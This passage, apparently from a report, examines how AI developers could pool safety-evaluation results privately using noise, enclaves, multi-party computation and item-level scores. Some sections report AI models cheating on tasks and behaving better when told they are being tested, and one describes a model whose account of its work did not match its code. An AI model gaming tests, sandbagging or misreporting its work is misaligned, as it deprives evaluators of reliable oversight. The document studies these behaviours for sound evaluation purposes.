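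Sinh and Ramon tested the method on 4,521 bank customers, treating each as a separate participant, and measured how closely age and account balance rose together. They used 9,042 of the roughly 10 million possible pairs. The mean squared error was up to 10,000 times smaller than with earlier methods, so a typical error was up to 100 times smaller. They did not test the Mann-Whitney statistic, but it is also an average over pairs. For such averages, Chaudhuri, Pandey and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Differentially Private U-Statistics* that applying an ordinary private average adds avoidable error, so accuracy depends on the method as well as on ε.

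*Federated Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing with Differential Privacy Constraints* (2024) proved, for an idealised testing problem, that sites sending one message each can do better if they all use the same random numbers, which developers could agree on in advance. Sites of unequal size are harder to deal with. *Federated Survival Analysis with Node-Level Differential Privacy* (2025) compared noisy survival curves from three sites with the exact curve from the pooled data. A standard test wrongly found a difference most often when one site had 90% of the data and the others 5% each, because noise of a fixed size overwhelmed the data from the two small sites.

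### Noisy medians and tails

A site can also find a quantile by counting. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a search that counts how much of the data lies below the middle of the range, keeps the half that must contain the quantile, and repeats. On a severity scale from 0 to 100, seven rounds narrow the range to less than one point, but each round uses part of the privacy budget. If a total ε of 1 is split equally among the rounds, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 10 transcripts. That error is negligible for the median of 1,500 transcripts, but only 30 transcripts lie above the 0.98 quantile, so an error of 10 could change that estimate substantially.

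*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) favors counting the data in wide bands and again in narrower bands inside them, because the wide counts help correct errors in the narrow ones. *Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error* (2025) gives a method for estimating several quantiles at once. It measures error in ranks, the number of places between the estimate and the correct position in the sorted data. If there are b possible values and m quantiles that are far enough apart, the largest error is at most proportional to (log b + log² m)/ε. This limit does not grow with the number of records, so pooling makes the error smaller as a share of the data. But severe scores may be far apart, so an error of even a few ranks could mean a large error in the score.

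### A trial in three French hospitals

Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues (2025) tested differential privacy on real patient data in *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research*. They compared the treatment of advanced lung cancer before and after the first wave of COVID-19, using data on 149 patients from hospitals in Toulouse, Reims and Suresnes. A new add-on for DataSHIELD applied Laplace noise to each hospital's results before the central computer combined them. They also ran the analysis without noise for comparison.

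They first tried values of ε close to 1, but the noise made the results unusable. They settled on 5 for averages and tables of counts, and 60 for t-tests. At these settings, most counts were off by no more than one or two patients. Six patients in the earlier period had received a particular drug combination, and the noisy table also showed 6. A rule that hides counts below 10 would have removed that figure.

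Averages were less accurate, with the mean length of the first treatment in the later period changing from 255 to 287 days. The p-value for the difference between the periods fell from 0.09 to 0.051, just above the usual cutoff for significance, even with ε at 60. Extremes were the least accurate. The noisy results gave the longest treatment as 525 days for the whole study but 1,360 days for the earlier period alone, and both can't be right. Developers comparing their most severe transcripts are likely to see similar problems.

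Ryffel and colleagues concluded that the analyses with and without noise agreed and that noise can work in practice, but their results support a more limited conclusion. They ran the two main statistical models only without noise, because a private version with a moderate privacy budget would have been too complex. The formal guarantee was also very weak. The values of ε in the table that compares the two periods add up to at least 155, and even one t-test with ε = 60 allows an attacker to become practically certain about a patient. This doesn't mean that the patients were exposed, because the hospitals still had DataSHIELD's other protections.

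The difficulty came partly from the small groups and partly from the choice of test. Each hospital had about 25 patients per period. By the formula above, the noise for a Mann-Whitney test at ε = 1 would have added about 47% to the variance of U at each hospital. That is a large increase, but the test would probably still have been usable, with a far stronger privacy guarantee than the t-test at ε = 60. The researchers suggest including more patients, accounting for the privacy budget more efficiently, and adding noise only once, after combining the hospitals' results under encryption. They estimate that the most demanding analyses would need about a thousand patients per hospital.

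### Setting the budget and making it last

Critics of differential privacy point out that somebody has to choose ε, and NIST calls how to do so an open question. Ryffel and colleagues chose theirs by testing which values gave useful results. AI developers could do the same and end up with a value that sounds scientific but gives no real protection. Defenders can reply that the choice of K is also arbitrary, since medical projects use 3, 5 or 10, and that ε at least has a fixed meaning that outsiders can check against the table above. Developers also don't all have to agree on one value. *Federated Learning of Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) gives a method for estimating a shared quantile when each site sets its own privacy budget.

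A harder problem is that developers run many evaluations. Suppose they make 100 comparisons using the same 3,000 transcripts, with a total ε of 1. Each comparison gets an ε of 0.01, and the noise has 80 times the variance of U. A comparison with 1,500 transcripts in each group would then be about as informative as a noiseless one with fewer than 20 in each. NIST notes that some variants of differential privacy give a tighter bound on the total ε when there are many releases, but with a slightly weaker guarantee. Transcripts from new users also have their own privacy budget.

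The developers could avoid much of the problem by releasing one noisy table and using it for every analysis. Further calculations on the table would not weaken privacy, because they would not use the raw data again. If each of the three developers published noisy counts for ten equally full bands at ε = 1, the noise would add roughly 16% to the variance of a Mann-Whitney test on the combined table, compared with 0.8% for a single test on pooled data. But the same table could also supply the median and any other comparison between the bands. The developers would have to choose the bands without looking at the scores, or use part of the privacy budget to choose them. They would also have to decide in advance which details to include, such as the type of task, and each extra detail would spread the same transcripts over more noisy counts.

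Adding noise still works poorly on small samples. *DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reported accurate results from a noisy federated version of the AUC, a rescaled form of U that measures how well a model separates two groups. *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) repeated the method on small datasets and described the results as "completely unusable". The later paper was promoting a rival method, but its finding fits the calculation above, in which the relative effect of noise grows as groups shrink. The threshold rule hides small counts altogether, so noise is clearly worse only where the counts are large enough to publish exactly.

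Noise is also harder to audit than a threshold. NIST warns that differentially private software, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong, and recommends using existing programs. Even with correct software, a developer could draw the noise several times and publish the version that made its safeguard look best. An auditor couldn't detect this from the published number. Generating the noise jointly, as Sinh and Ramon do, would make this harder because no single developer controls the noise, but their guarantees assume that everyone follows the protocol.

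## The case for computing on raw data inside a sealed environment

The threshold rule and added noise both make the released numbers less accurate. Developers could avoid that loss by running the analysis on the raw scores in a computation nobody can look into and releasing only the result. The three developers could then run an ordinary Mann-Whitney test on all 2,250,000 pairs, instead of the 36% they can compare separately. They could also compute exact medians and, if they had all used the same prompts, match their scores prompt by prompt. They could publish their combined count of 15 unsafeguarded transcripts above 90, although none of them may release its own count of 7, 5 or 3.

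The two main ways to do this are secure enclaves, which rely on special hardware, and secure multi-party computation, which relies on cryptography. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes the same choice for adding up data from many users' devices.

### How a secure enclave works

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read its memory. A cloud provider could therefore copy a customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both.

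The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the machine and read the memory would find only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave stops.

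Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the data out, so participants also need to know which program is running. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records the layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each participant sends the enclave a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the list of hashes. This process is called attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a current one. The participant then compares the hashes with the ones it expects, which it can work out by rebuilding the software from public source code. If the hashes and the random number match, the participant sends its data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.

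Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that takes two balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the signed hash before they upload anything. The one who started the enclave can turn it off, but has no other special power over it.

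Developers could compare severity scores in much the same way, because a program that computes U is short and contains no trade secrets. Testing a model is harder because its owner has to supply the code that runs it, and the evaluator may also want to hide its methods. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which do basic calculations and cannot send data over a network. Both parties review the visible code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.

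The guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together, or if a chip's secrets leak. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for example by inferring information from how long computations take. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) suggests repeating a test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that outsiders can choose which result to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but the data easier to steal, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Under the threshold rule the raw data never leave the sites, so no single failure could expose everyone's data. Developers could limit the damage from a broken enclave by uploading only scores, not transcripts.

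### Computing on numbers split into pieces

Secure multi-party computation is the general name for methods like Sinh and Ramon's, in which the participants work on scrambled data and see only the final result. To add up their counts of transcripts above 90, each of the three developers splits its count into three random numbers, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The largest might split its 7 into 52, −61 and 16. Each developer adds up the three pieces it now holds and publishes the sum. The published sums add up to 15, but no piece on its own reveals the count it came from. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so even the size of a piece gives nothing away.)

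Comparing values takes more work than adding them, but it is possible. Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues (2014) built *Rmind*, a statistics program that runs the t-test, linear regression and the Wilcoxon tests in this way. One of the Wilcoxon tests is also called the Mann-Whitney test.

Multi-party computation can also find medians and other quantiles, using the same repeated counting as the noisy search. In an older version, each participant announced its own count at every step, which could reveal the small counts that a threshold rule hides. *Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (Wang and Chau, 2023) presents a version that reveals only information about the combined data, gives exact answers, and still works if some participants break the protocol.

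Running a whole language model under multi-party computation is much more expensive. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, measured the cost of testing Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,153 prompts:

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Data sent in total |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party, no special protection | 0.053 | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 | 26 GB |
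| Multi-party computation | 12.3 | 199,000 GB |

The cryptographic method took about 230 times as long as the unprotected one. It also required everyone to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. Enclaves are therefore more practical for testing models at present, although either method could handle a few thousand scores.

### The first evaluation with real secrets

An outside evaluator usually has to send its prompts to the developer, which could then train on them, even by accident. The developer could instead give the evaluator its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but developers rarely agree to that. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements protected evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

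*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of an enclave by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and computing the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial showed that two organisations could approve a joint computation, but it did not test this with real secrets.

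In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, evaluated the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

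Google sent the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 chip, and AVERI sent in encrypted prompts. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the submission and approval of code. AVERI decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI never saw the weights and Google never saw the prompts or responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation of the same model, using its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest that the method could be particularly useful for sensitive tests by government bodies.

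Trask and colleagues did not publish the model's scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it. Other measurements are broadly similar. In Rajore and colleagues' test, the enclave added only about 1% to the running time. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report an overhead of 6.7% for a model with 744 billion parameters, rising to 33% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity. Their company, Tinfoil, provides enclave services, so it has an interest in low figures. Without a suitable graphics chip, the cost is far higher. Schnabl and colleagues used enclaves on ordinary processors and paid 21.7 times as much as for an unprotected graphics chip.

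The pilot's security had three acknowledged gaps. First, Gemini ran on some proprietary Google code, and replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that it therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the rest used only approved functions. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

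These gaps matter more because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the enclave. In arguing for enclaves, Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider has little reason to cheat the user, but here the provider's own model was being tested. The pilot is therefore better evidence that an enclave can prevent accidental leaks than that it could stop a developer determined to see the prompts.

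Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort, as they had in 2024, and that computing cost was no longer the main obstacle.

### Several developers in one enclave

The pilot tested one developer's model against one evaluator's prompts at a time. The simplest way to extend it to several developers would be for each to run its own evaluations and upload only the scores. Analyzing a few thousand scores doesn't require a graphics chip, and the developers could read every line of the analysis program, which would remove the problem of proprietary code. They would still need a joint agreement and a common harness to make their scores comparable, and they would probably want a cloud provider that was not a participant.

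An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that a developer uploaded all its transcripts. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave publishes its result in a public log together with hashes of the model and the test. Developers could publish hashes of their score files in the same way. An auditor could later check the uploaded scores against the developer's internal records, which would make it riskier to leave out bad results.

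A more ambitious approach would run the same prompts with the same harness on all the models inside enclaves. No developer could then leave out an embarrassing run, but this would work only for test prompts, not real user traffic. Rajore and colleagues built a platform that can run private tests on many models and publish a leaderboard, if the owners of the model and the test both agree. But the largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues describe secure clusters of that kind as a next step. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the chips could reveal secrets about the model.

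Grading would also have to change. AVERI's staff read Gemini's responses, but developers would not want competitors to read theirs. An automatic grader inside the enclave would keep the transcripts secret, but nobody could then find grading mistakes like those that made the Claude models look worse in OpenAI's jailbreak test. A neutral organisation could read a sample, if every developer trusted it.

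Developers might also refuse comparisons that could make them look bad. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the company under study could reject any research question. They suggest laws requiring companies to allow important research. If every developer in a pool has to approve the code, any one of them could block a comparison for all the others.

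### What the result gives away

An enclave hides the inputs but doesn't limit what someone can work out from the output. If the three developers publish their combined count of 15, the largest can subtract its own 7 and learn that the other two have 8 between them. If the largest and second-largest share their counts with each other, they can work out that the smallest has 3.

A Mann-Whitney test can leak the same kind of information. Suppose a developer runs the test on everyone's data, then changes one of its own no-safeguard scores from 90 to 100 and runs it again. Each transcript with the safeguard that scored between 90 and 100 was above the old score and is below the new one, so its pair with that score changes from +1 to −1 and U falls by 2. If U falls by 8, there are 4 such transcripts (ignoring ties), and the developer can subtract its own to find how many belong to the others. The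 enclave has worked as intended but has revealed a count that a threshold of 10 would have hidden. By repeating this with other scores, the developer could reconstruct the others' combined results.

Rmind, which runs on Sharemind, never releases the test statistic, according to Sharemind's documentation. The user chooses a significance level before running the test. Withholding the statistic reveals much less per test, but it also hides how large the difference is, which developers would want to know. Text is harder to control than numbers. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a second language model monitors and paraphrases what the other models in an enclave write, so privacy depends partly on how well that model does this.

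Developers could prevent the attack on U by approving a program that runs only once, on files that nobody can change afterwards. They would still need a rule for the output, but such rules reduce accuracy less inside an enclave. A threshold would apply to the combined counts, so the program could merge fewer bands. Differential privacy would add noise only once, to the final result. At ε = 1, the noise in the combined count of 15 would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 2.4 if each developer added its own. The two larger developers could still subtract their 12 transcripts, but they could no longer tell whether the smallest had 2, 3 or 4.

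## The case for sharing item-by-item scores

An enclave would let developers match their scores prompt by prompt without showing them to each other. But many AI evaluation researchers would rather see the scores published. They argue that averages and tables leave out information needed for a comparison, and that nobody can recover it afterwards.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues called for researchers to report results item by item in the journal *Science* in 2023. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, have since built a common file format for such results. Their public database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), from sources that used 31 formats. Each entry records who ran the test and, where known, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. An optional second file can hold the score, prompt and output for every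 item. A developer with a secret safety test could supply the item-level scores without the prompts or outputs.

Batzner and colleagues used these files to check published results by re-running three models on 14 benchmarks and comparing their scores with the official ones, item by item. On one reasoning test, the official run of a model called Pythia had produced empty answers, which all scored zero. The new run produced real answers, and their scores were low but not zero. Anyone who saw only the official average would have concluded that Pythia was bad at reasoning. In a safety test, an automatic grader might count an empty answer to a dangerous request as a refusal, so the same fault could make a model look safe.

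### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Item-level scores can reduce the margin of error when analysts compare two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in a test as a random sample of all the prompts it could have contained. A model's average score then depends partly on luck, because a different sample might have been easier or harder. If two models answer the same prompts, much of that luck affects both and cancels out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other.

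Suppose both models answer the same n prompts, their scores have the same standard deviation s, and r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. The variance of the difference between their averages is

2s²(1 − r)/n.

An analyst who has only each model's average and standard deviation doesn't know r, and has to use 2s²/n instead. Miller expects r to be positive even for unrelated models, since some prompts are hard for almost every model. At r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so an analyst with unpaired summaries would need twice as many prompts for the same precision. At r = 0.8 it would take five times as many. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of only a third at r = 0.5, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

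In the following invented example, model A fails 50 of 1,000 prompts and model B fails 36. The same two totals could come from very different patterns:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 33 | 2 |
| Only A fails | 17 | 48 |
| Only B fails | 3 | 34 |
| Neither fails | 947 | 916 |

Only the prompts on which the models differ help to show which is safer. If the models were equally safe, each model would be equally likely to be the one that fails on any of those prompts. In pattern 1, A fails on 17 of the 20, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. In pattern 2, A fails on 48 of the 82, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Both patterns have the same totals, 50 and 36, so a reader who sees only the totals can't tell whether the evidence is strong or weak.

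Models can also answer the same prompt differently from run to run, which weakens the correlation. In another of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts. Even if each prompt were equally hard for both models, the correlation between their scores would be only 1/3 with one run per prompt. Averaging four runs per prompt would raise it to 2/3. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison (the typical size of its random error) at about 4 percentage points on a test with 164 questions, and at 1 to 2 points if the analyst also averages repeated answers.

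Item-level scores also let outsiders check a developer's reported margin of error. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Treating them as unrelated gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but the correct figure was 1.34. Safety tests may have the same problem if they contain many rewordings of one dangerous request. Anyone can make the correction with item scores and a label for each group of related prompts.

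Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A 95% confidence interval calculated from them would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for analysing item-level scores, re-examined a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

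### Summaries that keep the pairs

A developer that has run both models on the same prompts can give readers enough for an exact paired t-test without releasing item-level scores. It can subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, then release the number of prompts and the mean and standard deviation of the differences. But when every score is a pass or a fail, these three numbers can reveal small counts. In pattern 1, a reader could use them to work out that B alone failed on exactly 3 prompts, a count that a threshold of 10 would have hidden.

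If two developers each hold the scores for one model, neither can calculate the item-by-item differences between the models. Publishing an error bar with each average doesn't solve this, because the margin of error for a comparison depends on which two models are compared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that one error bar per model can't in general serve every comparison on a leaderboard. Tables of score bands don't solve the problem either, because they show how many prompts fell into each band but not which ones.

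Developers could keep most of the benefit by agreeing in advance to divide the prompts into the same random blocks. With 1,000 prompts in 50 blocks of 20, each developer would release 50 block averages, and an analyst would subtract one developer's average from the other's in each block. Both models answer the same prompts in each block, so the spread of the 50 differences reflects the correlation between the models' scores. The resulting margin of error would be almost as reliable as one based on all 1,000 pairs. This should work well for severity scores but would not work for rare failures, because a block of 20 would typically contain about one failure, and the threshold rule would hide it.

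### When each developer holds only one group

Even if AI developers agree on the prompts, they differ from hospitals in a more basic way. Becher and colleagues assume that every hospital has both treated and untreated patients, so each hospital can compare its own two groups. The weighted within-site test then combines the results. If one hospital's staff record symptoms more strictly than another's, they do so for both groups, so the strictness has little effect on the comparison.

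A developer that tests only its own model has just one group. It has no second group to compare it with, so the number of within-site pairs is zero, compared with 36% of all pairs in the example of the three developers and their safeguard. The developers can still put their tables side by side, but the gap between two developers' scores is then the sum of two unknown quantities:

observed gap = difference between the models + difference between the harnesses (plus random error).

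More transcripts would reduce only the random error. Even a million from each developer would give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of the models and the harness, without showing how much came from the models. Releasing item-level scores wouldn't separate the two effects either, because the harness may shift the score on every item.

The shift can be large. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. One was 63.7 and the other 48.8, and the harness accounted for the difference. Readers often can't check for this because the sources leave out the details. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of results gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

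A shared set of prompts isn't enough if the harnesses add different instructions around them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable would cheat on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

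| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If one developer had tested Fable 5.2 with the line and another had tested it without, they would have reported rates of 7% and 34% for the same model. The line also affected the two models differently, doubling the gap between them from 23 to 46 percentage points. So even when one tester runs both models with the same harness, the measured difference depends partly on that harness. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the change for Fable 5.2 was too large to be noise.

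### Three ways to make the comparison fair

Developers can restore the missing comparison by each testing both models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each developer then has scores for both models from the same harness and can release paired differences instead of item-level scores. If both find that model A fails less often, the result probably doesn't depend on one company's harness. If they disagree, the size of the disagreement gives some idea of how much the harness matters.

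This design takes six cross-tests among three developers and thirty among six. A developer also knows best how to run its own model, so competitors' models may do worse in its harness for reasons unrelated to safety. The bias can instead favor competitors, as with OpenAI's stored jailbreaks, many of which were written against its own models. Developers are also unlikely to give competitors unreleased models to test.

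Developers that don't want to share their models can instead each test the same safeguard on their own model, with and without it. This design, used in the running example, is the closest match to a medical trial, with the safeguard in place of the drug. Each developer uses the same harness for both groups, so a strict grader at one company would not by itself make the safeguard look effective. If the developers also use the same prompts for both groups, they can pair the scores. They would then need a test for paired data, such as a t-test on the differences, because the Mann-Whitney test ignores pairing.

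The results would show only whether the safeguard helps and whether it helps more at some companies than at others, not which company's model is safest. The developers would also have to install the same safeguard. If one company's "output filter" blocks a whole reply and another's only removes a sentence, the companies are testing different treatments.

The simplest way to rank models is to have one outside organisation test them all. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, comes close to this. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. The tracker has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In the tracker's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and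 Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

Gray Swan holds the scores for every model, so it can pair them by item without releasing them. It also has less reason than a developer to favour a particular model. This matters because, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, most public safety data come from developers' own tests.

An outside tester still can't settle a comparison between two models with one benchmark. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan found the same cheating rate, 4.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On peralice's own benchmark, which was still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The two testers used different tasks and graders, and each result could be right for its own tasks.

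The averages also don't show where the cheating happened. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs everywhere. The first model has a specific fault that its developer could look for. On peralice's benchmark, most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. Scores for each scenario would show where a model cheated without revealing the text of any prompt.

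Outside testing also covers less than developers' own testing could. It usually has to wait until a model is available outside the company, and it can't include private user traffic. It doesn't fully protect the test either, because the developer can see the prompts unless it agrees to use an enclave.

### Choosing which results to report

All three designs assume that the published results are genuine and complete. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found that one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. According to Trask and colleagues, the developer then published only the top scorer.

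This kind of selection improves a score even when the versions are equally good. The best of 27 independent scores averages about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 1 point, the developer gains about 2 points without improving the model. Developers could do the same in a safety comparison by trying several graders, or several random samples of prompts, and releasing the table with the fewest failures. Every table would be accurate and could satisfy the threshold rule.

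Item-level scores make some forms of selection easier to see. If developers agree on 1,000 numbered prompts and one of them reports only 960, anyone can see which 40 are missing and whether other models tended to fail them. But item-level scores don't show that the developer ran the whole test 27 times. To find that out, an auditor would need a record of every run, made before anyone knew the results. Batzner and colleagues' database gives each run its own identifier, and nobody can alter an entry once it has been accepted, so both LLaMA 65B scores remain visible there. A developer can still choose not to submit a bad run.

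Developers have more reason to manipulate a number if something important depends on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that the measure could inform shared safety standards. Developers might, for example, agree not to pass a certain level until they could better monitor their models. Perplexity measures capability, not safety, but it illustrates what can go wrong when companies share a single summary number.

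Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls the underlying measure, pretraining loss, an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is gaming, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and so stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so look less capable than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, and harder to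 game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

Even honest developers would struggle to compare these numbers. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Batzner and colleagues show how much the units alone can matter. For identical predictions on the same text, the open model Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.5 averaged over tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.8 averaged over words.

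Developers would be tempted to manipulate a safety score in the opposite direction, to make the number of failures look low. They could make a model refuse requests that resemble the test, or recognise when it is being tested and behave better. Fable 5.2's results suggest that a model can change its behaviour in this way, whether or not anyone trained it to. Item-level scores could expose crude cases, such as a model that passes every old item and fails many new ones, but they would not expose a model that recognised the whole test.

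### What item scores could give away

Developers can reasonably reply that item-level scores may themselves be sensitive. No published work seems to show that scores without text have exposed a secret safety test. The known damage comes from leaked prompts. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training data of about half of 31 models. But scores could still leak information, and some of the possible ways apply directly to the designs above.

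If several developers use the same prompts, each knows the text of item 412 and can see from another company's published score whether that attack works on its model. They could learn this about a public model by trying the prompt themselves, so publishing the score adds little risk. For an unreleased model, or one tested with its usual safeguards switched off, a list of failed items would be a guide to its weaknesses.

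Outsiders who don't know the prompts could learn about them from the pattern of scores. An item that only models with strong chemistry skills fail is probably about chemistry. The group labels that analysts need to correct the margin of error would reveal more, especially if they gave the topic or the type of attack. Even if the evaluator shuffled the item numbers, someone could use the scores to match items between two releases. With pass-or-fail scores from ten models, there are 1,024 possible patterns of results for each item, so many items in a test of 1,000 could have a unique pattern.

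Evaluators sometimes identify items by a hash of the text instead of a number, so that two organisations can confirm that they used the same prompt. The hash hides the prompt only if nobody can guess it. Anyone who suspects that a particular jailbreak is in the test can calculate its hash and check whether that hash is in the list.

Scores alone may also be too little for the researchers who want them. When peralice first looked at the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, because Fable 5.2's description of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from those in the description. Finding this out required the transcripts, which developers have the strongest reasons to keep private.

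Developers could limit the risk by giving item-level scores to a neutral organisation, which would publish only paired differences and corrected margins of error. They could also use a separate set of prompts for the comparison and retire it afterwards, so that a leak would do little harm. Both options suit prompts written for a test, but not conversations with real users. Each item is then one person's conversation, so its score is a group of one, which K-anonymity forbids. Two developers' users also don't send the same messages, so there are no matching items to pair. Releasing item-level scores for real conversations would therefore put users' privacy at risk without making the comparison between developers more precise.

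## How much power the Mann-Whitney test loses

Developers can run an exact t-test from summaries, but not an exact Mann-Whitney test. For the three developers, 64% of the pairs used to calculate U combine transcripts from two companies, and comparing such a pair directly requires seeing both scores.

A test that skips most of the pairs need not be much weaker. Statisticians measure the loss by relative efficiency, the fraction of the sample that a full-data test would need to match the power of the restricted test. At a relative efficiency of 85%, the restricted test with 1,500 transcripts per group has the same power as a full-data test with 1,275. With good weights, the developers can skip 64% of the pairs and keep more than 99% of the efficiency.

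### Four substitutes for U

Becher and colleagues compared four ways to replace U. Three combine statistics that each site computes on its own data, and the fourth uses the pooled table.

Suppose site i has nᵢ transcripts without the safeguard and mᵢ with it, or Nᵢ in total. If the safeguard does nothing, the site's statistic Uᵢ is 0 on average and has the variance

Vᵢ = nᵢmᵢ(Nᵢ + 1)/3 × [1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(Nᵢ³ − Nᵢ)],

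where t is the number of transcripts that share a particular score, and the sum runs over all the different scores. The bracket equals 1 if no two transcripts have the same score, and shrinks as ties become more common.

The simplest substitute, the sum test, adds up the site statistics and divides by their joint standard deviation:

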